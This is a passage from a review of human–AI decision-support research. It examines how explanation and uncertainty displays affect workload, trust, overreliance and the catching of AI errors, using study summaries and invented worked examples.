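Two features of the experiment made this result more likely. First, the AI failed under particular weather conditions, and one of the extra screens showed the weather, so the added information included the clue people needed. In a hospital, nobody knows beforehand which screen will show the clue. Second, participants with extra screens had to make an additional judgment, which may account for some of the extra effort.

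*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), a follow-up, tested a much smaller addition, a one-sentence explanation shown with the AI's recommendation (for example, that the heating looked risky and the landing figures looked bad). Participants got the explanation, the extra screens, both, or neither. The AI was right 60 percent of the time for everyone.

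Final decisions were correct in about 70 percent of cases without help and in about 80 percent with any of the three kinds of help. Mental demand was significantly higher with help than without, but didn't differ significantly among the three kinds, so a single sentence seems to have taken about as much mental effort as three screens. Effort and frustration also rose a little with help, though not significantly.

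Although the scores were equal, people who saw only the sentence deferred to the AI slightly more often than those who saw the screens. A plausible reason is that the sentence gave a case for the AI's recommendation even when the recommendation was wrong, while the screens gave people information they could use to judge for themselves.

The evidence on how the sentence affects mental workload is uncertain because the groups may have differed in other ways. Of the 180 people, those with no help and those with only the screens had taken part in the earlier experiments. The researchers recruited the groups with explanations later.

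### Explaining security alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's advice about security alerts. The 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 alerts into real threats, harmless oddities and false alarms, with four alerts for each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Workload (0–100) | Correct decisions | Trust (0–100) | Seconds per alert |
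|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 37.5 | 65% | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Two or three written sentences | 42.1 | 71% | 62.7 | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual panel | 58.3 | 78% | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reasons | 49.6 | 82% | 77.9 | 19.1 |

A counterfactual explanation shows the user what would have changed the AI's advice. For instance, the AI would have given the alert a lower priority if the sender's address hadn't been on a list of known threats. On some alerts, people could also move sliders and watch the advice change. Workload was highest with this panel, and people spent an average of 7.2 seconds inspecting it for each alert. They also made significantly more correct decisions with it than with the confidence bar, about 75 of 96 compared with 62.

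Rajhans reports significantly better "trust calibration" with the counterfactual panel than with the confidence bar. But the scores come from a questionnaire on how much people trusted the system, and *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that high trust can be poorly calibrated. The share of correct decisions is better evidence that the panel helped.

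People didn't always make better decisions when they put in more effort. The bar with optional reasons took significantly less work than the counterfactual panel, and people did four percentage points better with it, though that difference could be chance. One reason may be that users opened the written reasons only for alerts they were unsure about. The study had 24 people, who each saw four alerts with each explanation, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study doesn't show how much effort it takes to use the AI's advice without one.

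### Does the comparison decide the result?

Most of these results would fit the explanation that a display saves effort if people would otherwise have to read the same material in a worse form, and adds effort if they would otherwise see only an answer.

| Study | Without the display | With the display | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felder and colleagues | The full trace as text | The same trace in blocks, with summaries | Lower |
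| Srivastava and colleagues | Six charts and advice | Three more screens and a judgment | Higher mental demand and effort |
| Srivastava and Feigh | Six charts and advice | One more sentence | Higher mental demand |
| Rajhans | A confidence bar | A counterfactual panel | Higher |

The table fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and questionnaires. People may have found ReTrace easy because its puzzles were easy. A proper test would give all participants the same task but show some only the model's answer, some the answer with the full trace as text, and some the answer with the trace in blocks. If the explanation is right, workload should be lowest with the answer alone, higher with the blocks and highest with the text.

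Felder and colleagues tested only the last two conditions, and they asked questions, such as when the model became confident, that people could answer only by examining the trace. At work, most people have no such questions to answer, and one participant admitted to giving up on reading traces. If someone who used to ignore the trace now spends five minutes exploring the blocks, the display has increased her workload, even though it makes the trace easier to read. The extra time is worthwhile only if she finds mistakes that she used to miss.

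In Rajhans's study, the bar with optional reasons included a good deal of extra material but added less workload than the counterfactual panel, so it matters whether people have to deal with an addition or can leave it closed. Different parts of workload can also move in opposite directions. When the Mars participants worked with the AI that was always right, the extra screens demanded more effort but made the task less frustrating. Averaging the six workload scales could have hidden both effects.

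In the operator and security studies, people made better decisions with the displays that took more effort than the simplest version. This does not justify making displays difficult on purpose, because designs that force people to reflect may also have lowered performance, according to *Engaging with AI* (2025).

### Saving effort by showing less

A designer can also reduce workload by simplifying the explanation. Ashraf Abdul and colleagues did this in 2020 with COGAM, a method for models that add up one curve per input. They estimated a chart's load by counting the visual chunks a reader must take in, and checked the count against the time people needed to read the chart. COGAM combines straight lines with curves that have more bends and are harder to read, so the designer can choose how much load to accept in return for accuracy. In their tests, it could reduce load without losing accuracy,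 or improve accuracy without adding load.

A bend in a curve can be due purely to chance, like the spike at age 57 in the invented pneumonia records. Straightening the curve there would save the doctor effort and improve the predictions.

However, accuracy over all patients is a poor guide to which details a doctor can do without. Showing only the two longest bars of the invented pneumonia score would make the display easier to read, but it would leave out the asthma entry, which should have made the doctor suspicious. Faults often show up in small contributions and odd bends, so a display that hides these by default should still flag any that contradict medical knowledge.

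### What load does to trust

People who find a system easy to use often trust it too. *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload* examined this link among 23 employees making pictures with an AI image generator. The title presents trust as the cause of lower workload, but people may also come to trust a tool because it has saved them work.

Lower mental workload does not always come with higher trust, so trust has to be measured separately. In *Collaboration Satisfaction in Human–AI Teams*, an online experiment with 100 people, those who worked in a team with an AI had a lower cognitive load than those in all-human teams but trusted their team less. The two effects cancelled out, and satisfaction with the collaboration stayed about the same.

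*Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) reports that handing mental work to an AI impairs confidence calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A doctor with poorly calibrated confidence is less able to judge when a result needs a second look.

Load may also change how people learn from experience with a system. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, published online August 14, 2026) examined whether load affects only some of the ways in which people update their trust. Its subtitle, "Evidence for Selective Pathway Effects", indicates that it does.

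An invented example shows why it matters which way of updating is affected. Suppose a doctor's trust in a model, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 2 points after each correct result and falls by 8 after each error. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, the average change per patient is

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0

and her trust stays where it is. Now suppose that a crowded display leaves her too busy to think about errors, so that each one lowers her trust by only 4 points. Her trust then rises by an average of 0.8 points per patient, or 20 points over 25 patients, although the model is no better than before. If the load instead halved the effect of correct results, her trust would fall by 20 points. In both cases she might give the display the same NASA-TLX score.

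The example covers only trust. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026), a trial registered in August 2026, is meant to study how cognitive load affects reliance.

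## Whether visual explanations help people reject wrong answers

A display can make an AI's reasoning easier to read without helping anyone catch its mistakes. The questions in the ReTrace study were too easy to test whether people caught more mistakes. The security analysts did better with the counterfactual panel, but they may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. Researchers have to count rejected wrong advice and accepted right advice separately to find out which.

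### Measuring selective reliance

Two rates are in common use:

overreliance rate = wrong answers the person accepts ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers the person rejects ÷ all right answers

Suppose again that an AI's advice is right for 80 of 100 patients and wrong for 20. The table shows what advice a doctor accepts with no chart and with each of two charts.

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Underreliance rate | Overreliance rate | Good decisions |
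|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 72 | 12 | 10% | 60% | 80 |
| Chart A | 78 | 18 | 2.5% | 90% | 80 |
| Chart B | 72 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 88 |

Like the persuasive display in the earlier example, chart A leads her to accept more advice but not to make more good decisions. It also makes her worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without a chart, she accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. Someone who accepted advice at random would have a gap of zero. Chart A shrinks the gap to 7.5 points, and chart B widens it to 70.

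The harm from chart A is easier to see when the AI is less accurate. If the AI's advice were right for only 60 patients and the doctor's rates stayed the same, she would make 70 good decisions without a chart, about 62 with chart A and 86 with chart B. Researchers often choose how many wrong answers people see, so accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

The rates also can't show whether the AI caused a mistake. A doctor who accepts wrong advice might have made the same decision by herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. They then count only the cases in which one of the two is right and the other wrong:

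relative AI reliance = times the person switches to right advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person keeps her own right answer ÷ times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

To calculate these ratios for the 100 cases, we also need the doctor's first answers. Suppose her first answer is right for 60 of the 80 patients for whom the AI is right, and for 10 of the 20 for whom it is wrong. For the other 10 of those 20, she makes the same mistake as the AI, because the only options are home and hospital. Suppose also that she never abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it.

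| Display | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Keeps her own right answer (of 10) | Corrects a mistake she shared with the AI (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 12 (60%) | 8 (80%) | 0 |
| Chart A | 18 (90%) | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Chart B | 12 (60%) | 10 (100%) | 6 |

Her overreliance rate without a chart was 60 percent, but in only 2 of the 12 cases where she accepted a wrong AI answer did she abandon a right answer of her own. In the other 10, her answer was already wrong.

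Neither ratio includes the last column. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration and leave them out, but they can be the most valuable ones. If a doctor has already decided to send the pneumonia patient home, and seeing the minus 4 for asthma makes her reconsider, the chart has helped her correct both her own mistake and the model's, but neither ratio would count this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler rates, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and two used a third approach that looks at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. An experiment that reports all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer would let readers calculate any of these measures.

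### Finding the faulty step in a solution

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which students checked an AI's solutions to school math problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room is 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50. A faulty solution might leave out the conversion from inches to feet, skip a step or use a number that isn't in the problem.

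The researchers analyzed results from 125 students, who each judged ten solutions in one of four formats. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step. One format was ordinary text. The other three showed the same reasoning as separate blocks of text, lines of simplified code, or a graph with arrows from each number to the results calculated from it. These three also put the problem beside the solution, summarized its key numbers, gave each quantity its own color, and had buttons for playing or stepping through the solution.

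| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on both accuracy measures, but they weren't significantly faster. The graph scored best, but it wasn't significantly better than the other two interactive formats for judging solutions. The color coding and the summary of key numbers, which all three share, may therefore have helped more than the arrows did.

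The scores for judging solutions are hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time without reading the solutions would have scored 90 percent, more than the average in any of the four groups. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. Since each student saw only one correct solution, the study provides very little evidence on how often people reject correct answers.

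Finding the faulty step is a better test. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who always answered "incorrect" and picked a step at random would be right 14 to 25 percent of the time. The rise from 66.1 to 85.2 percent is therefore hard to explain just by students answering "incorrect" more often.

The statistics also contain a mistake. In the test comparing all four formats, Zhou and colleagues report the same result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different measures would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of the results are probably wrong. The direct comparisons between the graph and ordinary text have separate values, which still support a difference (p = 0.003 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for finding the faulty step).

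### More confidence without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that visual explanations did not help people reject wrong AI answers to visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a pattern with a missing panel. The 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

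Participants' accuracy was 37.0 percent when they worked alone, 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 at the same three points. The AI's answer improved accuracy, and the explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy further. These averages combine heatmaps and text, and a small benefit from either could easily go undetected in a sample of 27.

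A second experiment with 100 new participants used puzzles on which the AI was wrong four times out of ten. Neither heatmaps nor written explanations significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. People who saw written explanations accepted 84.2 percent of the right answers, but when the AI was wrong they found the right solution only 16.2 percent of the time. (This isn't quite the same as an overreliance rate of 83.8 percent, since a person can reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.)

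### Trading one error for another

Explanations often change how willing people are to follow advice in general, whether it is right or wrong. When people become more willing, they reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice, and the reverse happens when they become less willing.

The clearest example is *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, Delft University of Technology, 2025), in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Everyone decided first and then saw the AI's advice. One group had a dashboard with five ways to examine the model, including SHAP bars, effect curves and a what-if control. Other groups used the same five tools through a chat assistant, which either offered menus or used a language model to answer typed questions.

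| What people saw with the advice | Switched to right advice | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with menus | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

These results are much like those in chart A. When the AI was wrong, people with the dashboard kept their own right answers about half as often as people without explanations, and people with the language model gave up nearly nine in ten of theirs. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and no group was as accurate on average as the AI alone. People with the language model spent almost three times as long on the study as those without explanations and were one percentage point more accurate. The figures for keeping one's own answer are fairly rough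 because the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications.

The tests in He et al. don't support the claim in their abstract that the chat assistant can give people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard. When asked to name the three most important inputs, people using the language model matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than people using the dashboard.

In 2021, Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan gave people interactive controls to explore how an AI's prediction depended on its inputs, in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would break the law again. People found the AI more useful when the explanations were interactive, but their decisions improved little. The researchers warned that the controls might reinforce people's biases.

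Other studies show different versions of the same trade:

- In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations included similar examples than when they showed only the important inputs. But people who saw examples kept their own right answers less often than people with no explanation.
- *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse from an image classification task with 126 people. Explanations shown with confidence scores helped people keep their own right answers, but also made them less likely to switch to right advice.
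- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

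Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had a better outcome. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw highlights on the words in the review that had influenced it. People with highlights switched to right advice 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent without them, a difference just at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). They kept their own right answers 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent without highlights, which isn't a significant difference.

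Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people agree with the AI, because people who saw them did not keep their own answers significantly less often. That is plausible, but a study of this size could easily miss a small drop. The practical gain was also small, with people's final answers correct for 56.3 percent of the reviews with highlights and 53.9 percent without, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

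### Clinicians and security specialists

Most of these participants were not experts in the task, and specialists might get more from an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations used heatmaps to show which parts of each image matched parts of the model's training images.

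The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's predictions and to 14.3 when explanations were added, but the second drop wasn't significant. Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often the clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was more accurate than theirs and ignored it when it was less accurate. They did so 65.8 percent of the time without explanations and 69.2 percent with them, also not a significant change. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

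With ten people, the study could detect only large effects. The researchers also compared the stages using a test meant for two separate groups, although the same people took part in both, which made real differences harder to detect. But participants had had more practice by the later stages, which could explain some of the improvement.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49 percent of the images before seeing explanations and 98 percent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said the explanations had helped them were more likely to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would improve. A hospital that wanted to use these explanations would have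 to test them on its own staff.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 457 hospital clinicians had to identify why patients couldn't breathe properly. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which should have exposed the bias, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

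Explanations can also lower specialists' overall trust in a system without helping them decide which advice to reject. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with knowledge of computer security who had to decide which internet domains to block. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI less, but they found the task no more demanding and performed no better. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a dangerous domain, and that seeing how the AI separated dangerous domains from safe ones made them doubt it.

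### The average effect

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations over the AI's advice alone, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

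Even that estimate may be too high. In the studies with the greatest risk of bias, for example because they didn't explain how they assigned people to groups, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. In the studies with the lowest risk, they added 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations.

These averages measure how well people performed, and a small average gain can mask opposite effects. If one study tested something like chart B and another tested a chart that made people follow a poor model, the two results could cancel out. Explanations can also improve performance just by making people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are. In that case, the doctor isn't really supervising the AI, and the hospital would get even better results without her.

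### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh effort against benefit when they decide whether to look at an explanation. People may accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

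An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose that an AI is right 80 percent of the time and that a right answer is worth 20 minutes of a person's time. Assume also that she always gets the answer right if she does the task herself, that a check always reveals an error, and that she then has to do the task herself. The net value of each choice, in minutes, is

accept = 0.8 × 20 = 16

do the task = 20 − time for the task

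check = 20 − time for the check − 0.2 × time for the task

| Task and explanation | Accept | Do the task | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute task, 8-minute check | 16 | 10 | 10 | Accept |
| 10-minute task, 1-minute check | 16 | 10 | 17 | Check |
| 1-minute task, 1-minute check | 16 | 19 | 18.8 | Do the task |

In the first row, the person reasonably accepts every answer, including the wrong ones, because checking the explanation takes nearly as long as doing the task. In the last row, the explanation is as quick to check as in the second, but it makes no difference because the task is so easy. The stakes also matter. If a right answer were worth 60 minutes, accepting would be worth 48 minutes in the first row and doing the task would be worth 50, so she would stop accepting blindly even with the slow explanation. Raees and Papangelis likewise report that people overrely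 less when being right matters more to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by having an AI tell people the way out of mazes and, in some conditions, explain its answer. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) note in *Guided By AI* that the explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. Spotting a highlighted path that runs through a wall is much easier than solving a large maze.

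Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, including the maze. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the combination did better even when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

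The pattern is striking, but it is less conclusive than a successful prediction, because Fok and Weld were sorting experiments whose results were already published. Verification can also be one-sided. If the path in an explanation crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there might still be another way out of the maze.

The argument does explain why feature attribution so often fails to help people reject wrong answers. The four bars of the pneumonia score show how the model got to 20 percent, but a doctor can't use them to check whether the patient will survive. At best, she notices something that makes no medical sense, such as the minus 4 for asthma. Fok and Weld acknowledge this, but warn that people often explain such oddities away. By contrast, students in Zhou and colleagues' study could check each step of the math solutions with simple arithmetic, and the graph showed them which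 numbers to compare.

In an experiment by Ha and colleagues, labels on an AI's suggestions didn't significantly affect how often people used the suggestions, how many wrong ones they accepted or how much they trusted the AI. The researchers analyzed results from 392 people who looked for posts about illness on a map of a fictional city during an epidemic. For 307 of them, an AI suggested ten posts at a time. Some saw only dots, while others also saw the keyword that had most influenced the AI, its confidence, or both.

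But everyone could read a post by moving the mouse over its dot, and had to do so before tagging it. Checking already took so little effort that a keyword could hardly reduce it. Of the suggestions people accepted, 1.5 percent were wrong in an easy version of the task and 3.0 percent in a hard one. Ha and colleagues call this share overreliance, although they divide the wrong suggestions people accepted by all accepted suggestions, not by all wrong ones. By their measure, the doctor without a chart would score 14 percent (12 of the 84 answers she accepted) instead of 60 percent.

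Cohen and colleagues' third experiment is harder to fit into Fok and Weld's scheme. It gave 80 participants logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the AI was right on six of each person's ten questions. Fok and Weld had classed written explanations for a logical reasoning task as not allowing verification. But participants who saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5 percent of the answers right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's answer. They accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2 percent instead of 62.5) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5 percent instead of 27.5). They were also the only group to do better than the AI.

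The researchers also tested explanations that experts had written for an earlier study, and with these only 55.5 percent of answers were right. People's ability to verify an answer therefore seems to depend on how the explanation sets out the argument as well as on the kind of task. A reader can compare each claim in a clear written argument with the question, whereas a heatmap over a visual puzzle shows the areas the AI used but not the rule it applied. The result still needs repeating, because each group had only 20 people and Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for two different measures, as Zhou and colleagues also did. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

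### Making people think before they accept

A designer can also leave the explanation as it is and make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. People had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, wait for it, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the answer and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

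Cognitive forcing makes accepting an answer slower. If the person in the first row of the calculation had to wait eight minutes for the accept button, she could check the explanation during the wait without spending any extra time. But she would also have to wait for the 80 percent of answers that are right.

People who decide first can still be swayed by a persuasive display afterwards. Everyone in the Delft experiment chose before seeing the AI's advice, and those with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the advice contradicted them. He and colleagues also tested a version of the chat with menus that reminded people of the three inputs behind their first decision and encouraged them to compare these with the AI's reasons. People kept their own right answers 26 percent of the time with these menus and 23 percent of the time in the ordinary version, which is no real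 difference. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat.

Partial explanations are a gentler way to encourage effort, because they show only some of the reasons and leave the user to work out the rest. In a maze, the display might highlight the first half of the path and let the user find the second half. Raees and Papangelis connect this with research on encouraging people to reflect on their decisions. But the cost-benefit account suggests that partial explanations could also do harm, because they make checking slower. They should help people who would otherwise glance at the full path and accept it, but hinder people who would have followed it to the end. An experiment could test this by recording how long each participant looks at a full explanation, then giving half of the participants partial ones.

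Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and asking for a second opinion among the approaches that improved people's reliance on AI. They found no effect for several kinds of explanation, including some based on examples and some based on important inputs. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used people without special knowledge of the task. A crowd worker loses perhaps a few cents by accepting a wrong answer, so by the same cost-benefit reasoning she has much less reason to check it than a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home.

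## How showing uncertainty changes reliance

Cognitive forcing slows people down on every answer, including the right ones. Showing uncertainty could instead direct their effort to the answers most likely to be wrong. An explanation, such as the minus 4 for asthma, gives a doctor something specific to question in one patient's score, whereas an uncertainty mark only shows her which patient's score to question.

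Suppose a clinician has time to check 20 of 100 results, and 20 of the 100 are wrong. If she picks at random, she will find about 4 errors. If the display marks 20 results as uncertain and 12 of them are wrong, she can find those 12 by checking the marked results. She still needs the patient's records, or an explanation, to work out what went wrong. The other 8 errors are unmarked, and she may accept them more readily than if the display marked nothing.

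### Uncertainty in the data, the model and the prediction

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) use the common division of uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from chance and ambiguity in the cases themselves. Two pneumonia patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and collecting more records of the same kind won't change that. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance when its training data included few patients over 90. More records can reduce this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty of a single prediction combines both kinds.

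One way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose two patients each have a predicted 20 percent risk of death. For the first, the copies' predictions range from 19 to 21 percent, all below the 22 percent threshold for admission. For the second, they range from 8 to 35 percent, so the doctor has good reason to examine him herself. The first patient may still die, since one in five patients with a 20 percent risk does.

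A display can also show the two sources separately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a panel that showed a melanoma score for each skin image and a reliability score, which measured how well the image fitted the model's training images. For one image, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100, which alone would have suggested that the model was almost certain, but the reliability score was only 11.

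None of this would reveal the asthma problem. Every copy of the model would learn roughly the same minus 4 from the hospital's records, so the range would be narrow.

### When a confidence score can be believed

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that of 100 results marked 80 percent, about 80 are right. To check this, researchers sort past results into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

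ECE = Σ (results in group ÷ all results) × | share right − average confidence |

If a model is right on 70 of 100 results marked 90 percent confident and on 60 of 100 marked 60 percent confident, the calibration error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

Calibration error can be much larger. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked it out from 24. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, chose correctly in 53 percent of 554 placements but gave its choices an average probability of 97 percent. The calibration error was 0.44.

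A careful reader who sees these probabilities might sensibly check every placement marked 90 percent or lower. Because the average is 97.3 percent, at most 27 of 100 placements can be marked that low. About 47 of the 100 are wrong, so she would leave at least 20 errors unchecked even if every placement she checked were wrong.

Rescaling can correct the average probability without making the scores better at separating right placements from wrong ones. When the researchers flattened the probabilities with a single constant, the mean fell to 53 percent and the calibration error to 0.16. But in a random pair of one right and one wrong placement, the right one had the higher score about 64 percent of the time before rescaling and 62 percent after it, where chance would be 50 percent. A display needs scores that separate right results from wrong ones as well as being calibrated. A model that is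 right 80 percent of the time and marks every result "80 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which results to check.

Some errors also barely change the uncertainty scores. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models' stated uncertainty rose along with their errors. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent but barely changed the uncertainty, because the models often switched to a look-alike with almost as much confidence as before.

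### Ways to draw uncertainty

An error bar is a line through an estimate that marks a range, such as 12 to 31 percent. The viewer has to know what the range means, since a bar that covers 95 percent of likely values looks like one that covers 50 percent. The bar also stops abruptly, although a value just outside it is nearly as likely as one just inside.

A shaded range does the same for a forecast over time. The band runs along both sides of the forecast line. Its width on a given day shows how uncertain the forecast is, and its height on the chart shows the predicted amount. People can easily confuse the two.

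A quantile dotplot replaces the range with things to count. The software divides the forecast into, say, 20 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each. Here is an invented forecast of how many nurses a late shift will need:

| Nurses needed | Dots |
|---|---|
| 5 | ●● |
| 6 | ●●●●● |
| 7 | ●●●●●● |
| 8 | ●●●● |
| 9 | ●● |
| 10 | ● |

If the ward has scheduled 8 nurses, 3 of the 20 dots lie above 8, so the chance of a shortage is 15 percent. A ninth nurse would reduce it to 1 in 20, or 5 percent. An error bar for the same forecast would run from 5 to 10, which shows that a shortage is possible but not how likely it is. Twenty dots are too few to show rare events, though, because a 1 percent chance of a disaster might not get a dot.

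An animated display shows one possible outcome at a time (7 nurses, then 6, then 9), and the viewer gets a sense of how often the number exceeds 8. She doesn't need to know what an interval is, but she has to keep watching and remember what she saw. Even a viewer who counts perfectly may get the wrong impression from a short animation. If each frame has a 15 percent chance of showing a shortage, 20 random frames will include exactly 3 shortages only about a quarter of the time.

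### Nurse schedules with and without a shaded band

Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecasts with a shaded uncertainty band on 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Participants used three versions: a line alone, a line with a 95 percent band, and a line with the band and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened. A note on the screen explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

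The score for each question in the table combines the share of people's answers that were correct days with the share of all correct days that they named. A perfect score is 1.

| | Line only | Line and band | Band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the least care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
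| Days with the least uncertain care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days with the most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

People read the forecasts fairly well but mostly failed to find the uncertain days. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, and the note didn't fix this.

The band significantly lowered people's confidence in their decisions compared with the line alone. This can be appropriate, since a manager who learns that a forecast could be off by two nurses should be less sure of it. But she also needs to know which days' forecasts are less certain so that she doubts the right ones. People who answered the three forecast questions better were not significantly more confident, though with 16 participants the study could have missed a modest link.

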